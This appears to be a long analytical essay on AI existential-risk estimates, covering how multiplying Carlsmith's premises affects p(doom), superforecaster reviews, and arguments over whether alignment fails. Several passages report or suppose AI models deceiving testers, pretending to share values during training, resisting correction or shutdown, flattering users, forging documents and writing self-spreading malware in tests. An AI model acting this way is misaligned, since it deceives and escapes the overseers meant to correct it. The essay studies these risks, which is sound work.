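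Soares's reasons for his high numbers on these two premises overlap considerably. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he says alignment needn't be extraordinarily difficult, only too hard to finish between one team getting a sufficiently capable AI and somebody deploying one. He expects people to deploy systems with visible flaws, for example because a foreign government has already stolen the code and is using it more recklessly. Carlsmith expected developers to have years to work with and learn from weaker systems. He also thought the head of an AI company who saw a system planning to kill everyone would do much more than retrain it until the plans disappeared.

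Disempowerment is the premise that contributes most to the difference between their estimates. Soares argued that few AIs would be capable of a trillion dollars of damage but incapable of killing everyone. An AI improving quickly could pass through that range in a weekend. Carlsmith was sympathetic, and said he had been thinking of revising his number for this premise because the two kinds of event might be more closely correlated than he had allowed.

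Soares and Carlsmith disagreed more about whether people would learn from a survivable disaster. Soares pointed to the coronavirus pandemic, which he called a 10-trillion-dollar warning shot about biological risks, and predicted that governments still wouldn't end the research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling but replied that Chernobyl and Three Mile Island had provoked a strong reaction against nuclear power. He thought an AI that crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people would lead to research bans and even threats of war. Soares accepted that such a disaster might be enough but thought it unlikely, because the AI would have to be so precisely limited.

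Carlsmith attributed the difference to being somewhat more optimistic than Soares about many things at once, such as the ease of alignment, the speed of AI progress and the competence of governments. He therefore thought that many premises Soares put above 90 per cent had a substantial chance of being false, and together these chances lowered his overall estimate.

### Do pessimists give high numbers at every step?

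The 2023 forum post that called multiplying stages systematically misleading used these reviews as evidence. Its author converted each reviewer's answers to log odds (a scale that spreads out probabilities close to 0 and 1) and calculated the correlation across reviewers between answers for each pair of the six premises. The correlation was positive for thirteen of the fifteen pairs, meaning that reviewers who gave a higher number for one premise tended to give a higher number for the other.

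If each correlation were as likely to be negative as positive, and independent of the rest, at least thirteen of the fifteen would be positive only 0.4 per cent of the time. The author added that readers should give this almost no weight. The fifteen correlations are not independent, because every premise appears in five of them. Also, a result that chance would rarely produce can still be likely to have come from chance. The author also questioned whether the post would have included the calculation if it had come out the other way.

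The handling of the data is another reason for caution. The author left out the anonymous computer scientist and filled in Soares's missing answers by splitting his two answers of 95 per cent into equal factors, which gave every premise after timing 97 or 98 per cent. Soares's own answers to the six premises were less uniform. Thorstad's answers of 0.1 and 0.5 per cent are also extreme on a log-odds scale, and with so few reviewers, one person can affect several correlations.

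If the pattern is real, it shows that people who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about others, which would be unsurprising if each has a general outlook on technology and government. The post suggests, for example, that someone who expects sudden jumps in AI's abilities will probably think both that alignment is hard and that an AI could take over, and that someone who thinks society is bad at resisting strong incentives will expect people both to build the AI and to deploy it recklessly. But each reviewer might still have conditioned every step correctly. To show otherwise, the author would need to find inconsistent answers from the same reviewer, as Soares did when he compared his two versions.

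In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith saw little reason why the technical difficulty of alignment should depend on when AI arrives or how competently people respond. Our estimates of the steps may still be correlated, because learning that Yudkowsky was right about one would be a reason to trust him on the rest. Carlsmith suggested an argument with only two parts: how likely AI of this kind is by 2070, and how likely MIRI is to be right about the danger if it comes.

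For example, someone might think AI has a 65 per cent chance of arriving, and a 10 per cent chance that MIRI is right that catastrophe would then be 95 per cent likely. This alone adds 6 per cent to their total, more than Carlsmith's original estimate.

### The superforecasters' reviews

The forecasting company Good Judgment also put Carlsmith's premises to 21 superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting competitions. It classed about half of them as AI experts. They answered separately in September 2022, then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined in, and gave final answers in May 2023. Open Philanthropy paid for the project.

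| Premise | Soares | Carlsmith | Superforecasters, 2022 median | Superforecasters, 2023 median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI feasible by 2070 | 85% | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Strong incentives | 100% | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment hard | 90% | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Serious failures | 95% | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Humanity disempowered | 95% | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 100% | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product | 69% | 5% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
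| Stated total | over 77% | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

In their final answers, the superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about each of the first three premises, including alignment, but far more optimistic about the last three. If we split the gap between their estimate and Soares's by logarithms, as before, those last three premises account for about 90 per cent of it and alignment for only 8 per cent. Someone could accept much of MIRI's case about alignment and still have a very low p(doom) if they expect people to contain alignment failures.

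Carlsmith thought the last premise, to which he gave 95 per cent and they gave 40, was largely an ethical question. The premise is that it would be a catastrophe for humanity to lose power permanently. A person might disagree if they thought the AIs would run things well, and skill in forecasting is little help with such a judgement. Aschenbrenner gave the premise 50 per cent, partly because he thought the AIs' values might even turn out better than ours.

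The products and totals in the superforecasters' columns don't support an argument for or against multiplying steps, because different people supply the median for each premise and the medians need not multiply to anyone's total. The product of the medians was three times the median total in 2022 and about a fifth of it in 2023.

Individual answers are better evidence, and they clearly show that pessimists are not the only people whose steps and totals are inconsistent. One of the experts gave six numbers that multiply to 0.4 per cent and a total of 15 per cent. Another gave numbers that multiply to less than 0.01 per cent and a total of 5 per cent. Both gaps are proportionally far larger than Kokotajlo's. Each expert's total equals their number for disempowerment, so they may have answered that question with the overall chance of disempowerment, without assuming the earlier premises.

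The superforecasters also answered a question that had no list of premises. They gave a 6 per cent chance that loss of control over artificial general intelligence would destroy humanity or drastically limit its future by 2200, if such AI exists by 2070. This is well above their 1 per cent for Carlsmith's scenario, but the two figures are only loosely comparable, because the question covered another 130 years and assumed that the AI arrives by 2070, which they thought only 40 per cent likely. Carlsmith noted that this 40 per cent is technically compatible with their 80 per cent for his timing premise, since the two questions define AI differently, but he wasn't sure that the definitions differ enough to justify the gap.

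Carlsmith lowered his estimate only somewhat in response. He had already assumed that many thoughtful people would disagree with him, he found few of the written arguments persuasive, and he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on questions decades away, where they have less of a record. These are reasonable grounds for not adopting 1 per cent. But he accepted that he should lower his estimate at least a little, because higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more confident. The same reasoning applies to someone whose estimate is 95 per cent.

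### Numbers that other people have filled in

*The Economics of p(doom)* contains a table that might look like further evidence. It lists well-known people's total estimates of doom beside values for the four components of the paper's formula: arrival, takeover, misalignment, and resistance to correction in an AI that starts out aligned. Yudkowsky's row has 95 per cent for arrival and 100 per cent for both takeover and misalignment.

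The economists Growiec and Prettner, not Yudkowsky, chose those components to fit totals they took from an online list kept by the campaign group PauseAI. They say the values are only illustrations, that nobody should attribute them to the people named, and that as far as they know no expert had given estimates for these four components.

Someone else worked out the numbers in Yudkowsky's row from his total of 95 per cent, and many other sets of numbers would have fitted equally well. For example, giving 98 per cent each to arrival and takeover, and 99 per cent to one of the two kinds of failure, also produces a total of 95 per cent. The table has three different sets of components that each give a total between 15 and 20 per cent. Quoting Yudkowsky's row as proof that high estimators are certain of misalignment would therefore be circular.

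Kokotajlo's row shows how much such reconstructions can differ from a person's own answers. For a total of 70 per cent, it gives 95 per cent to arrival and 80 per cent to each of the other three components. In his review of Carlsmith's report, he was less sure that the AI would be feasible (77 per cent by 2070) but much surer that serious failures would lead to disempowerment (95 per cent). The two lists define their steps differently, and he may also have changed his mind in the several years between them.

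The 70 per cent is the most recent figure for Kokotajlo here, though the economists give no date for it. In 2025, he told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that nobody yet knows how to specify an AI's values. He also now seems to expect AI soon. He and his colleagues had just published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which artificial general intelligence arrives by 2027 and AI takes over by 2030. A scenario isn't a probability, but if he were now certain that the AI will arrive, his old numbers for the five later steps would give 57 per cent. To reach 70 per cent without bypass routes, those steps would have to average about 93 per cent, compared with 89 in his review.

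Soares and Lifland do not seem to have published updated answers to Carlsmith's questions. Soares's book assumes that someone builds superintelligence, the step he once doubted most. His old answers for what follows, 81 and 90 per cent, are the closest on record to a step-by-step estimate from either of its authors. Both are below the 95 to 99 per cent that Alexander guessed for MIRI, though Soares said at the time that his numbers were probably too low.

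## How asking for the steps changes the answers

If someone with a very high estimate becomes less confident when asked for the steps, the original belief may have been poorly supported, or the question may have distorted a sound belief. Soares's estimate fell from 77 to 69 per cent when he moved from three premises to six, and nobody can yet check either number against the outcome. Psychologists have made similar comparisons using questions with known answers.

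In one experiment, two groups considered 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Beijing. For each quantity, people in the first group named a value they were 90 per cent sure was too high, or one they were 90 per cent sure was too low. The second group saw the medians of these values and gave the odds that each was above the true figure. If the way of asking made no difference, the second group should also have been about 90 per cent sure. Instead, their median odds were 3 to 1, or 75 per cent.

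The first group was overconfident, as its 90 per cent claims were right only 76 per cent of the time. The second group's claims averaged 66 per cent and were right 74 per cent of the time, so it was too cautious. Someone with a high estimate whose confidence falls when asked for the steps may have been overconfident at first and too cautious afterwards, so a critic needs to know which errors each way of asking tends to produce.

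### Judging a chain as a whole

In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel asked people to choose between bets. The first paid out if they drew a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red. The second paid out if they drew a red marble seven times in a row, putting it back each time, from a bag in which 90 per cent were red. Most people preferred the second bet, although it wins only 48 per cent of the time. Most also preferred the first bet to a third, which paid out if they drew at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag in which 10 per cent were red, and which wins 52 per cent of the time.

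The usual explanation is that people start from the chance of a single draw, 90 or 10 per cent, and adjust it too little. They therefore overestimate the chance that every event in a series happens and underestimate the chance that at least one does. If doom requires several steps, survival needs only one of them to fail, so both errors make doom look too likely. For example, six steps at 95 per cent each give a 74 per cent chance of doom, but someone who starts at 95 and adjusts by feel might well say 85.

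The bias reverses if doom has many separate routes. A nuclear reactor can fail if any one essential part fails, and people who consider each part's reliability tend to underestimate the danger from the whole reactor. Someone with a high estimate can argue that the public makes this mistake about AI. We can't tell which way the bias pushes a person's p(doom) until we decide which steps are required. The size of the bias is also unclear, because the bets differed by only two percentage points and people knew the chance of every draw.

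### Listing ways to live and ways to die

In *Support Theory* (1994), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler argue that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. An event seems more likely when its description names particular ways it could happen, which they call unpacking, and less likely when the alternative is unpacked.

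In one study, students estimated the chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a natural cause. The average estimate was 58 per cent, but separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73 per cent. For unnatural causes, the single estimate averaged 32 per cent, while the separate estimates added up to 53 per cent. More than nine in ten American deaths are natural, so asking about causes separately made the estimate for natural causes more accurate and the estimate for unnatural causes less accurate.

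If a critic asks someone with a high p(doom) to consider a lasting ban, a breakthrough in alignment, effective oversight and an AI that leaves people alone, survival will probably seem more likely and their estimate will fall. If a supporter then lists engineered plagues, automated armies and gradual economic displacement, the estimate is likely to rise again. Neither change shows that the first estimate was wrong. *Support Theory* also reports that listing possibilities has a stronger effect when the evidence fits several of them. News that an AI had deceived its testers would fit almost every item on a list of ways doom could happen, and could make each seem more likely.

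People also tend to neglect whatever a list leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied this with diagrams of reasons a car might not start. The full diagram had seven branches: battery, starting system, ignition, fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". People divided 100 imagined cases of a car failing to start among the branches and put about 8 in the last one.

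Another group saw the diagram without the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems", which should have risen to about 47 cases in 100. People put only 14 there and gave most of the rest to the branches they could see. Fischhoff and colleagues found that experienced mechanics overlooked the missing branches too. Later experiments in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) traced the problem mainly to memory, since people don't readily think of causes that nobody has mentioned. People were also unsure which branch a cause belonged to, which added to the error.

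Physicians judging short descriptions of patients have also tended to discount possibilities that nobody had listed. AI forecasters have far less experience to draw on than mechanics or physicians. Someone who works through Hanania's eight reasons for survival will probably give too little weight to a ban, which is missing from his list. Adding it would correct that error and lower their p(doom).

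A critic can often tell whether a changed estimate is a correction or a distortion by asking what changed the person's mind. If someone with a high estimate says she had forgotten that governments might ban the technology, she has a reason to lower her number. If she had already considered everything on the list and still lowers her number, the change is probably due to the question's wording.

### The pull towards even shares

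Craig Fox and Robert Clemen concluded in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005) that people given a list of possibilities start by assigning each an equal probability, then adjust too little for what they know. Their answers therefore depend on how the questioner divided up the possibilities. People who knew more about the subject showed less of this bias, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed some.

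Someone who splits probability equally among the listed outcomes starts doom at 50 per cent if the list is doom and survival, but at 25 per cent if it is doom, a ban, successful alignment and successful oversight. The same person gives a required step one half, because it either happens or doesn't. Soares warns in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that people who try to look reasonably uncertain about n steps in this way end up near 1 in 2ⁿ for the chance that all of them happen.

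Even a small shift towards 50 per cent at each step can greatly lower a high estimator's total. Suppose she is 99 per cent sure of each of six steps but says 90 because 99 sounds immodest. Her total falls from 94 to 53 per cent. When the steps are requirements for survival, the effect depends on how many there are. If someone who gives survival a 5 per cent chance put each of three requirements at even odds, her estimate of survival would rise to 12.5 per cent and her p(doom) would fall. Even odds would raise her p(doom) only if there were five or more requirements.

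Carlsmith's total stayed at about 5 per cent when he went from six steps to three. If he had reached that figure by giving roughly even odds at each step, as Soares suspected, it should have risen about eightfold. Soares's own total rose by only about an eighth when he used the shorter list. Carlsmith knew his first answer when he wrote the second version, so his consistency is weak evidence, but neither man was simply giving even odds. The 1-in-2ⁿ rule describes people who do, so a critic has to check someone's actual numbers before applying it to them.

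### Harms's hundred years

*Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* imagines a forecaster who gives humanity a 99 per cent chance of surviving each year of a century, multiplies those chances, and gets a 63 per cent chance of extinction. Multiplying yearly chances is a sound method. Life insurers use it to work out how likely a 30-year-old is to reach 80, and it works because they have death records for every age. The forecaster has no such records for a year like 2093. He also uses the same chance for every year, although someone imagining 2093 has to suppose that humanity has already survived for decades.

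A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose the forecaster thinks superintelligence is equally likely to be harmless or to have a 2 per cent chance of killing everyone each year. His chance of extinction in the first year is 1 per cent, as in Harms's example. But if people are still alive after 67 years, superintelligence is probably harmless, and the chance of surviving the next year is 99.6 per cent. His chance of extinction over the whole century is 43 per cent, compared with 63 per cent if the yearly risk stayed at 1 per cent.

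The example is a fair warning to Adelstein, but it does not refute his estimate, because he used five stages, gave them different numbers and offered reasons for each. The warning also applies to a pessimist who assigns 99 per cent to every step because of a general sense that AI is dangerous. Harms wants forecasters to think through the details of each imagined world, as critics ask people with very high estimates to do.

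### Whether breaking estimates up makes them more accurate

In *Divide and Conquer?* (1993), Max Henrion, Gregory Fischer and Thomas Mullin tested whether people estimate quantities better by breaking them into parts. People estimated quantities that the researchers could look up, sometimes directly and sometimes part by part. Breaking them up made the estimates neither more accurate nor better calibrated. This undermines any general claim that a decomposed estimate deserves more trust simply because someone has shown the working. It doesn't settle the argument about AI, because working out a quantity from its parts is a different task from judging a chain of events.

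In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere suggests giving some probability to each of two explanations when a list of steps like Carlsmith's produces a lower figure than people expected. The method may be biased, or catastrophe may really need several things to happen. Sempere felt social pressure to accept the first explanation because Soares had argued for it, and he was uneasy about ignoring the second.

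Kokotajlo's steps multiplied to 44 per cent, but his stated total was 65. Someone who trusted both methods equally could settle on about 55. If a person's stated total is 95 per cent and her steps multiply to 69, giving the steps a quarter of the weight would lower her estimate to 88.5. To stay above 90, she would have to give her stated total more than four times as much weight as her steps. Averaging is crude because it treats the two answers as separate evidence when both come from the same person, but it is still better than assuming that all the error is in the answer she dislikes.

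Sempere also recommends asking whether the concepts in a list are sound enough to support a chain of reasoning, and how likely catastrophe is if they aren't. He thinks many of the original arguments were about a kind of AI unlike today's systems. The higher someone's estimate is, he says, the more they should move it back towards 50 per cent to account for things nobody has thought of. Harms thinks the same unknowns should instead make people doubt the story in which humans stay in power. Both are right to allow for surprises, but an estimate that is already at 95 per cent has much further to fall than to rise.

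### Whether discussing the details moved anyone

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, tried to find out why informed people disagree so much about AI risk. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), it brought together 22 people in two groups. The concerned group, all specialists, had a median estimate of 20 per cent for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, had a median of 0.12 per cent. The two groups looked together for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds.

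Neither group moved far towards the other. The participants expected that learning the answer to one of their best questions would close only about one percentage point of the roughly 20-point gap. When the institute asked about a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, the medians were much closer, at 40 per cent for the concerned group and 30 for the sceptics. Changing the event and the deadline narrowed the gap far more than weeks of discussion had. However, the concerned group's median was well below one half, so the project is weak evidence of how someone whose estimate is 95 per cent would respond.

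*Conditional Trees* (2024), also from the institute, tested whether better questions would help. Researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find 75 events that would substantially change their views of AI risk. A separate panel of eight superforecasters then estimated how much the answer to each question would change their forecast of extinction by 2100. On average, the questions set for 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting websites. The events need not be required steps toward extinction, so this method may find events that would change a forecaster's mind but that a list of preconditions would miss. However, measuring how informative a question is this way depends on forecasters correctly predicting their own reactions.

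Writing out the steps seems to have changed few individuals' overall estimates. Soares and Kokotajlo both kept theirs above the product of their own numbers for the steps. Carlsmith later raised his without revising any of his premises.

One reason may be that people's answers to different steps reflect a single outlook. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of beliefs. Experts who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think humans could always switch them off and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. Those who expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control were more likely to think researchers should worry about catastrophe.

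Agreement among several judgements can make a person too confident. Psychologists have found that people predict a student's final average more confidently from a first year of straight Bs than from a mixture of As and Cs. But indicators that always agree may only repeat the same information, and predictions from independent indicators are usually more accurate. Someone who assigns a high probability to each of six steps may feel that six considerations support her estimate when all six rest on one view of what AI will be like. A critic can check this by asking what evidence she has for each step that would still hold if she were wrong about the others.

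### A procedure for asking

These results suggest an order in which to question a high estimator.

1. Agree on the event, the deadline and the condition, and write down the total before mentioning any steps. In one experiment, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. Their median answers were 25 and 45. If a meaningless number can do this, a product on the page will affect the next total that someone gives.
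2. Ask for the required steps, each on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and for the chance of doom by any other route. Ask in how many of 100 such cases the step would happen, since people's answers about frequencies depend less on unpacking.
3. Repeat the exercise with a shorter or longer list, preferably after a delay and without showing the earlier results.
4. Ask what survival requires, again step by step, and include the chance of surviving in some way that isn't on the list.
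5. Show the person all the results and ask for the total again, along with the reason for any change.

Suppose a researcher goes through this and sees no bypass routes to doom and no unlisted ways to survive. The table gives her answers.

| Question | Her answers | Doom | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total, asked first | 95% | 95% | 5% |
| Three steps to doom | 98%, 96%, 95% | 89% | 11% |
| Six steps to doom | 97% each | 83% | 17% |
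| Six requirements for survival | 65% each | 92% | 8% |

The drop from 89 to 83 per cent could easily be an effect of the longer list. But her chance of survival is above 5 per cent in every breakdown, including the last, where giving even odds on every question would have put doom at 98 per cent, so her first total was probably too high. If the survival questions had put doom at 97 per cent instead, that result would have been above her first total while the others were below it, and she would have had much less reason to change her estimate.

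Suppose she now settles on 90 per cent. With six equally likely steps, each step then needs a probability of 98.3 per cent, and the critic should hold her to this figure instead of the 99.1 per cent that her first answer required. The remaining gap between 83 and 95 is worth publishing alongside the 90, because it shows readers how much her estimate depends on the way someone asks, which an average would not show.

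Someone else might answer between 94 and 96 per cent every time. This would show that her beliefs are consistent and that she accepts what they imply about each step. The critic would then have to argue about the evidence for the steps.

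## Testing the step that alignment fails

Adelstein disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares mainly about whether a superintelligence built with methods like today's would have goals fatal to humans. In *The Problem*, a 2025 introduction to the danger, MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond soon and aggressively. Extinction requires this alignment failure, and also that somebody builds superintelligence, the AI wins, and nobody survives. If those other three together have a probability of 95%, MIRI must put the probability of alignment failure at 94.7% or higher to reach 90% overall.

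### How much evidence 95 per cent takes

The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. At 50 per cent they are 1 to 1, and at 95 per cent they are 19 to 1. Evidence changes them by this rule:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if it is false)

Someone who starts at 50 per cent therefore needs evidence that is 19 times more likely if alignment fails than if it succeeds. Carlsmith gave 40 per cent to a related claim, that safe systems would be much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive. Someone who starts at 40 per cent needs evidence that is about 28 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. The table includes Adelstein's 30 per cent estimate for catastrophic misalignment by default.

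| Starting probability | Factor to reach 80% | Factor to reach 95% | Factor to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9 | 44 | 231 |
| 40% | 6 | 28.5 | 149 |
| 50% | 4 | 19 | 99 |
| 80% | – | 4.75 | 25 |

An argument that alignment will fail can raise someone's estimate only as far as they trust the argument. Suppose an argument would make failure 99 per cent likely if it were sound, and someone who rejected it would put the chance at 50 per cent. To reach 95 per cent, they have to be 92 per cent sure that the argument is sound. A second, independent argument helps a great deal if either would be enough alone. With 80 per cent trust in each, there is a 96 per cent chance that at least one is sound, and the estimate rises to 97 per cent. If the conclusion requires every argument to be sound, trust in each has to be much higher.

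Some people with high estimates of doom start with a chance of alignment failure well above 50 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares think that most goals that could make an AI act friendly would have terrible results if a powerful AI pursued them hard. If only one in 20 of the goals that fit an AI's training were safe, and training picked among them at random, the chance of alignment failure would start at 95 per cent. But nobody knows how to count goals, and training does not pick at random. The two sides disagree mainly about how strongly training favours the safe goals.

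### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Developers train an AI by strengthening whatever inside it produced good results. They can see the results, but with current tools they cannot identify the AI's goals by examining its insides. Harms cites a prediction market that gave researchers only a 21 per cent chance of fully interpreting GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, by 2028.

In *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained…*, from their book's online resources, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that has learned to paint a barn red. It might care about smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks, and any of these would lead it to paint the barn. They give a more realistic example in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, where an AI's training is consistent with both "help the user" and "get the user to say you helped". They think chatbots' flattery shows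 that today's AIs have learned something closer to the second goal. Harms adds that if slaveholders had trained an AI on their own approval, it would have learned to defend slavery.

If this argument is sound, good behaviour in training cannot show that an AI has the goals its developers wanted. The argument does not establish which goals the AI does have, and the book's thesis is true only if those goals are fatal.

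Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that an AI's values don't have to match anyone's exactly, because people's values already differ and a future shaped by somebody else's values need not be a disaster. Thorstad makes a similar point with the example of a system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea, which is misaligned but hardly a threat.

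Nobody knows how large a difference between an AI's values and human values people could survive. Grace expects the difference to be small, provided that training doesn't produce an AI that only pretends to share its trainers' values. Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile, because leaving out one part of it, such as the dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. Grace answers that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong, but programs that learn from photographs almost never leave out the nose. People make that mistake when they draw from memory, and they make the same kind of mistake when they try to write down human values.

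Pretence is a serious exception. An AI that knew it was in training could pretend to hold the intended values until it was free, and Grace accepts that its real values could then be almost anything. Harms also doubts that examples can cover situations that don't exist yet. He imagines a digital copy of a person that edits itself until it wants only to work as an accountant. Almost nothing in a language model's training covers how to treat such a being, and a world with superintelligence would presumably contain many new things as strange as this.

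An AI can also learn what people value without caring about it. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether, if it were a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares would not be reassured, because training rewards that kind of answer. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, another of their online answers, they describe chatbots that can explain why it is wrong to feed a vulnerable person's delusions, but feed them anyway hours into a conversation. Thorstad's test does weaken the old worry that an AI would misunderstand an instruction because nobody had spelled out the exceptions.

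To threaten everyone, an AI also needs goals that reach far into the future. Grace points out that a player who cares only about winning a timed chess game has no reason to spend that time gathering resources. She thinks companies may want AIs that behave like someone trying to make Walmart profitable, with no drive to reshape the world to do so. MIRI replies that an AI can finish long, complicated projects only if it keeps returning to its goal despite obstacles, and that companies are deliberately building AIs that do this. Harms, who researches AIs without dangerous ambition, thinks such systems may be possible but says that nobody knows how to ensure that an AI turns out this way.

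MIRI's reply is strong for AIs that run projects lasting months or years, but it gives less reason to expect goals so large that an AI would want the whole planet's resources. An AI could be very persistent about finishing a bridge and have no use for more resources once the bridge was built.

### What evolution can prove

Squirrels hide nuts by instinct. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that evolution could find this instinct long before it could produce a squirrel clever enough to understand winter and plan for it. Humans evolved a taste for sugar in much the same way, because sweet food used to be nourishing. When people became clever enough to invent sweets and contraception, they used them to satisfy their desires in ways that no longer served reproduction. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI training to leave behind similar urges, which would lead the AI away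 from its developers' aims once it had new options.

Evolution proves that long selection for one thing can produce intelligent creatures that want something else. To show that the same will probably happen with AI, someone with a very high estimate of doom also has to show that AI training resembles evolution in the ways that matter.

Adelstein doubts this because developers want an AI to behave well in new situations and can train it for them, whereas evolution could not prepare anyone for contraception. Harms accepts that this is an important difference and a reason for some hope. But he doubts that developers will foresee technologies nobody has invented, and he doesn't see the companies trying.

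Adelstein also argues that evolution favoured animals that reproduced, whatever they believed. He thinks that if it had strongly favoured animals that cared explicitly about passing on their genes, such animals would now exist. Harms answers that AI training has the same limitation, since the reward depends on what the AI does, not on what it believes. In their discussion, Adelstein said he was thinking of the people who inspect an AI during training, who act a little like animal breeders.

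Breeding seems a closer comparison to AI training than natural selection does. People bred wolves into dogs that are mostly gentle with humans, even in cities, where no wolf ever had to live. But breeders had thousands of years, and a dog that turned on its owner could never threaten everybody.

Adelstein and Harms disagree more directly about punishment. Adelstein thinks that if developers penalise attempts to kill or disempower people heavily enough, the resulting AI shouldn't make such attempts. Harms replies that developers can only penalise what an AI does in training, and he doubts that today's models get much practice at declining to take over the world. If developers staged opportunities to do so, a clever AI might recognise the test and learn only to pass it. Adelstein also hopes that lessons from training will generalise widely. Harms argues that if they do, a desire for resources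 could generalise too, because an AI that loses time or computing power during a task usually does worse at it.

Suppose that evolution had a 95 per cent chance of failing as it did if training usually fails to pass on its target, and a 50 per cent chance if training usually succeeds, since evolution is a blind process. Its failure is then 1.9 times as likely on the pessimistic view, which would raise someone's confidence in that view from 50 to 66 per cent. To get the full factor of 19 from this example, they would have to think that evolution had only a 5 per cent chance of failing in a world where training usually works.

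### One attempt at the real thing

All safety testing happens while an AI is too weak to kill everyone, but its good behaviour has to continue once it is strong enough to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares call these two periods Before and After, in a passage reproduced in *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say in *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility* that even in the best case developers won't get an AI's goals exactly right at first, and will have to keep correcting them. They expect a capable AI to resist correction by default, because an AI that lets people replace its goal is less likely to achieve the original one.

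If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, any error that remains when the AI becomes powerful enough is permanent. To show that the error is also fatal, they still need their earlier arguments about training. Their case therefore mostly needs all three arguments, and a reader who doubts one cannot simply rely on the other two.

Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for Asterisk, objects that humanity is limited to one attempt only if there is a sharp break between the AIs people can study safely and the one that matters. If AI improves steadily, each generation can teach researchers something about the next. Yudkowsky responded to an earlier version of her review that his arguments do not depend on a sudden jump in ability, but she was not persuaded.

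*A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* offers a better defence than the book does. Even if AI's abilities rise smoothly, an AI that could take over with 95 per cent confidence would be in a significantly new situation, because no earlier AI had that choice. A bank clerk who has handled small sums honestly for years might behave differently with the key to the vault. His record is still some evidence of how he would behave, and it would be stronger evidence if the bank had tried him with steadily larger sums. Gradual progress therefore strengthens the objection but doesn't fully answer the argument.

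Researchers might also get help from AIs before the dangerous stage. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes a scenario in which 10,000 copies of the most competent and trustworthy researchers, running at ten times human speed, do 50,000 years of work in six months. Harms replies that people could not trust the results of a misaligned AI, and that checking most of its work would not be enough. He compares alignment to computer security, where one hole in a bank's software can lose the bank all its money. Yudkowsky worries that a proposal's predictions could all come true while the AI is weak, and that the proposal could then fail once the AI is strong.

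If the 50,000 years of work produced a far better understanding of AI, the book's thesis, which assumes an understanding like today's, would no longer apply. So the prospect of such help is a better reason to lower one's p(doom) than it is to doubt the thesis.

### Evidence from today's AIs

Both sides find support in how current systems behave. In *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares list cases in which AIs misbehaved. During testing, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals, forged legal documents and tried to write self-spreading malware. In a scenario Anthropic invented, nine of ten models showed, or at least acted out, a willingness to kill a person to avoid an update. Adelstein attributes such results largely to models being confused about what the testers wanted.

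An observation helps settle the disagreement only if one side expected it more than the other did. The table compares what each side would have expected.

| Observation | High estimators | Optimists | Which side it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIs are helpful to most users | Expected, since developers train for it | Expected | Neither |
| AIs deceive or threaten people in staged tests | Expected | Occasional, and often due to confusion | High estimators, somewhat |
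| More training makes a known fault rarer | Expected on the surface | Expected | Optimists, slightly |
| Early chatbots' written reasoning contained no serious plans for a takeover | Expected, since they were not strategic enough | Expected | Neither, or optimists slightly |

The third row is hard to interpret because training against a visible fault may either remove it or teach the AI to hide it. Anthropic said the final version of Claude Opus 4 behaved roughly like other models on the market. An optimist would conclude that developers found a problem and largely fixed it. MIRI warns that rejecting AIs for dangerous thoughts can drive those thoughts "underground", where later tests won't find them.

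Misbehaviour in tests can be evidence that alignment will fail only if good behaviour would have been evidence against it. Suppose someone who puts the chance of failure at 50 per cent thinks worrying test results are 90 per cent likely if alignment is going to fail and 60 per cent likely if it isn't. Seeing those results should raise their estimate to 60 per cent, and seeing good behaviour instead should lower it to 20 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares can say that ordinary helpfulness fits their theory, but the more kinds of good behaviour they explain this way, the less support they can claim from bad behaviour.

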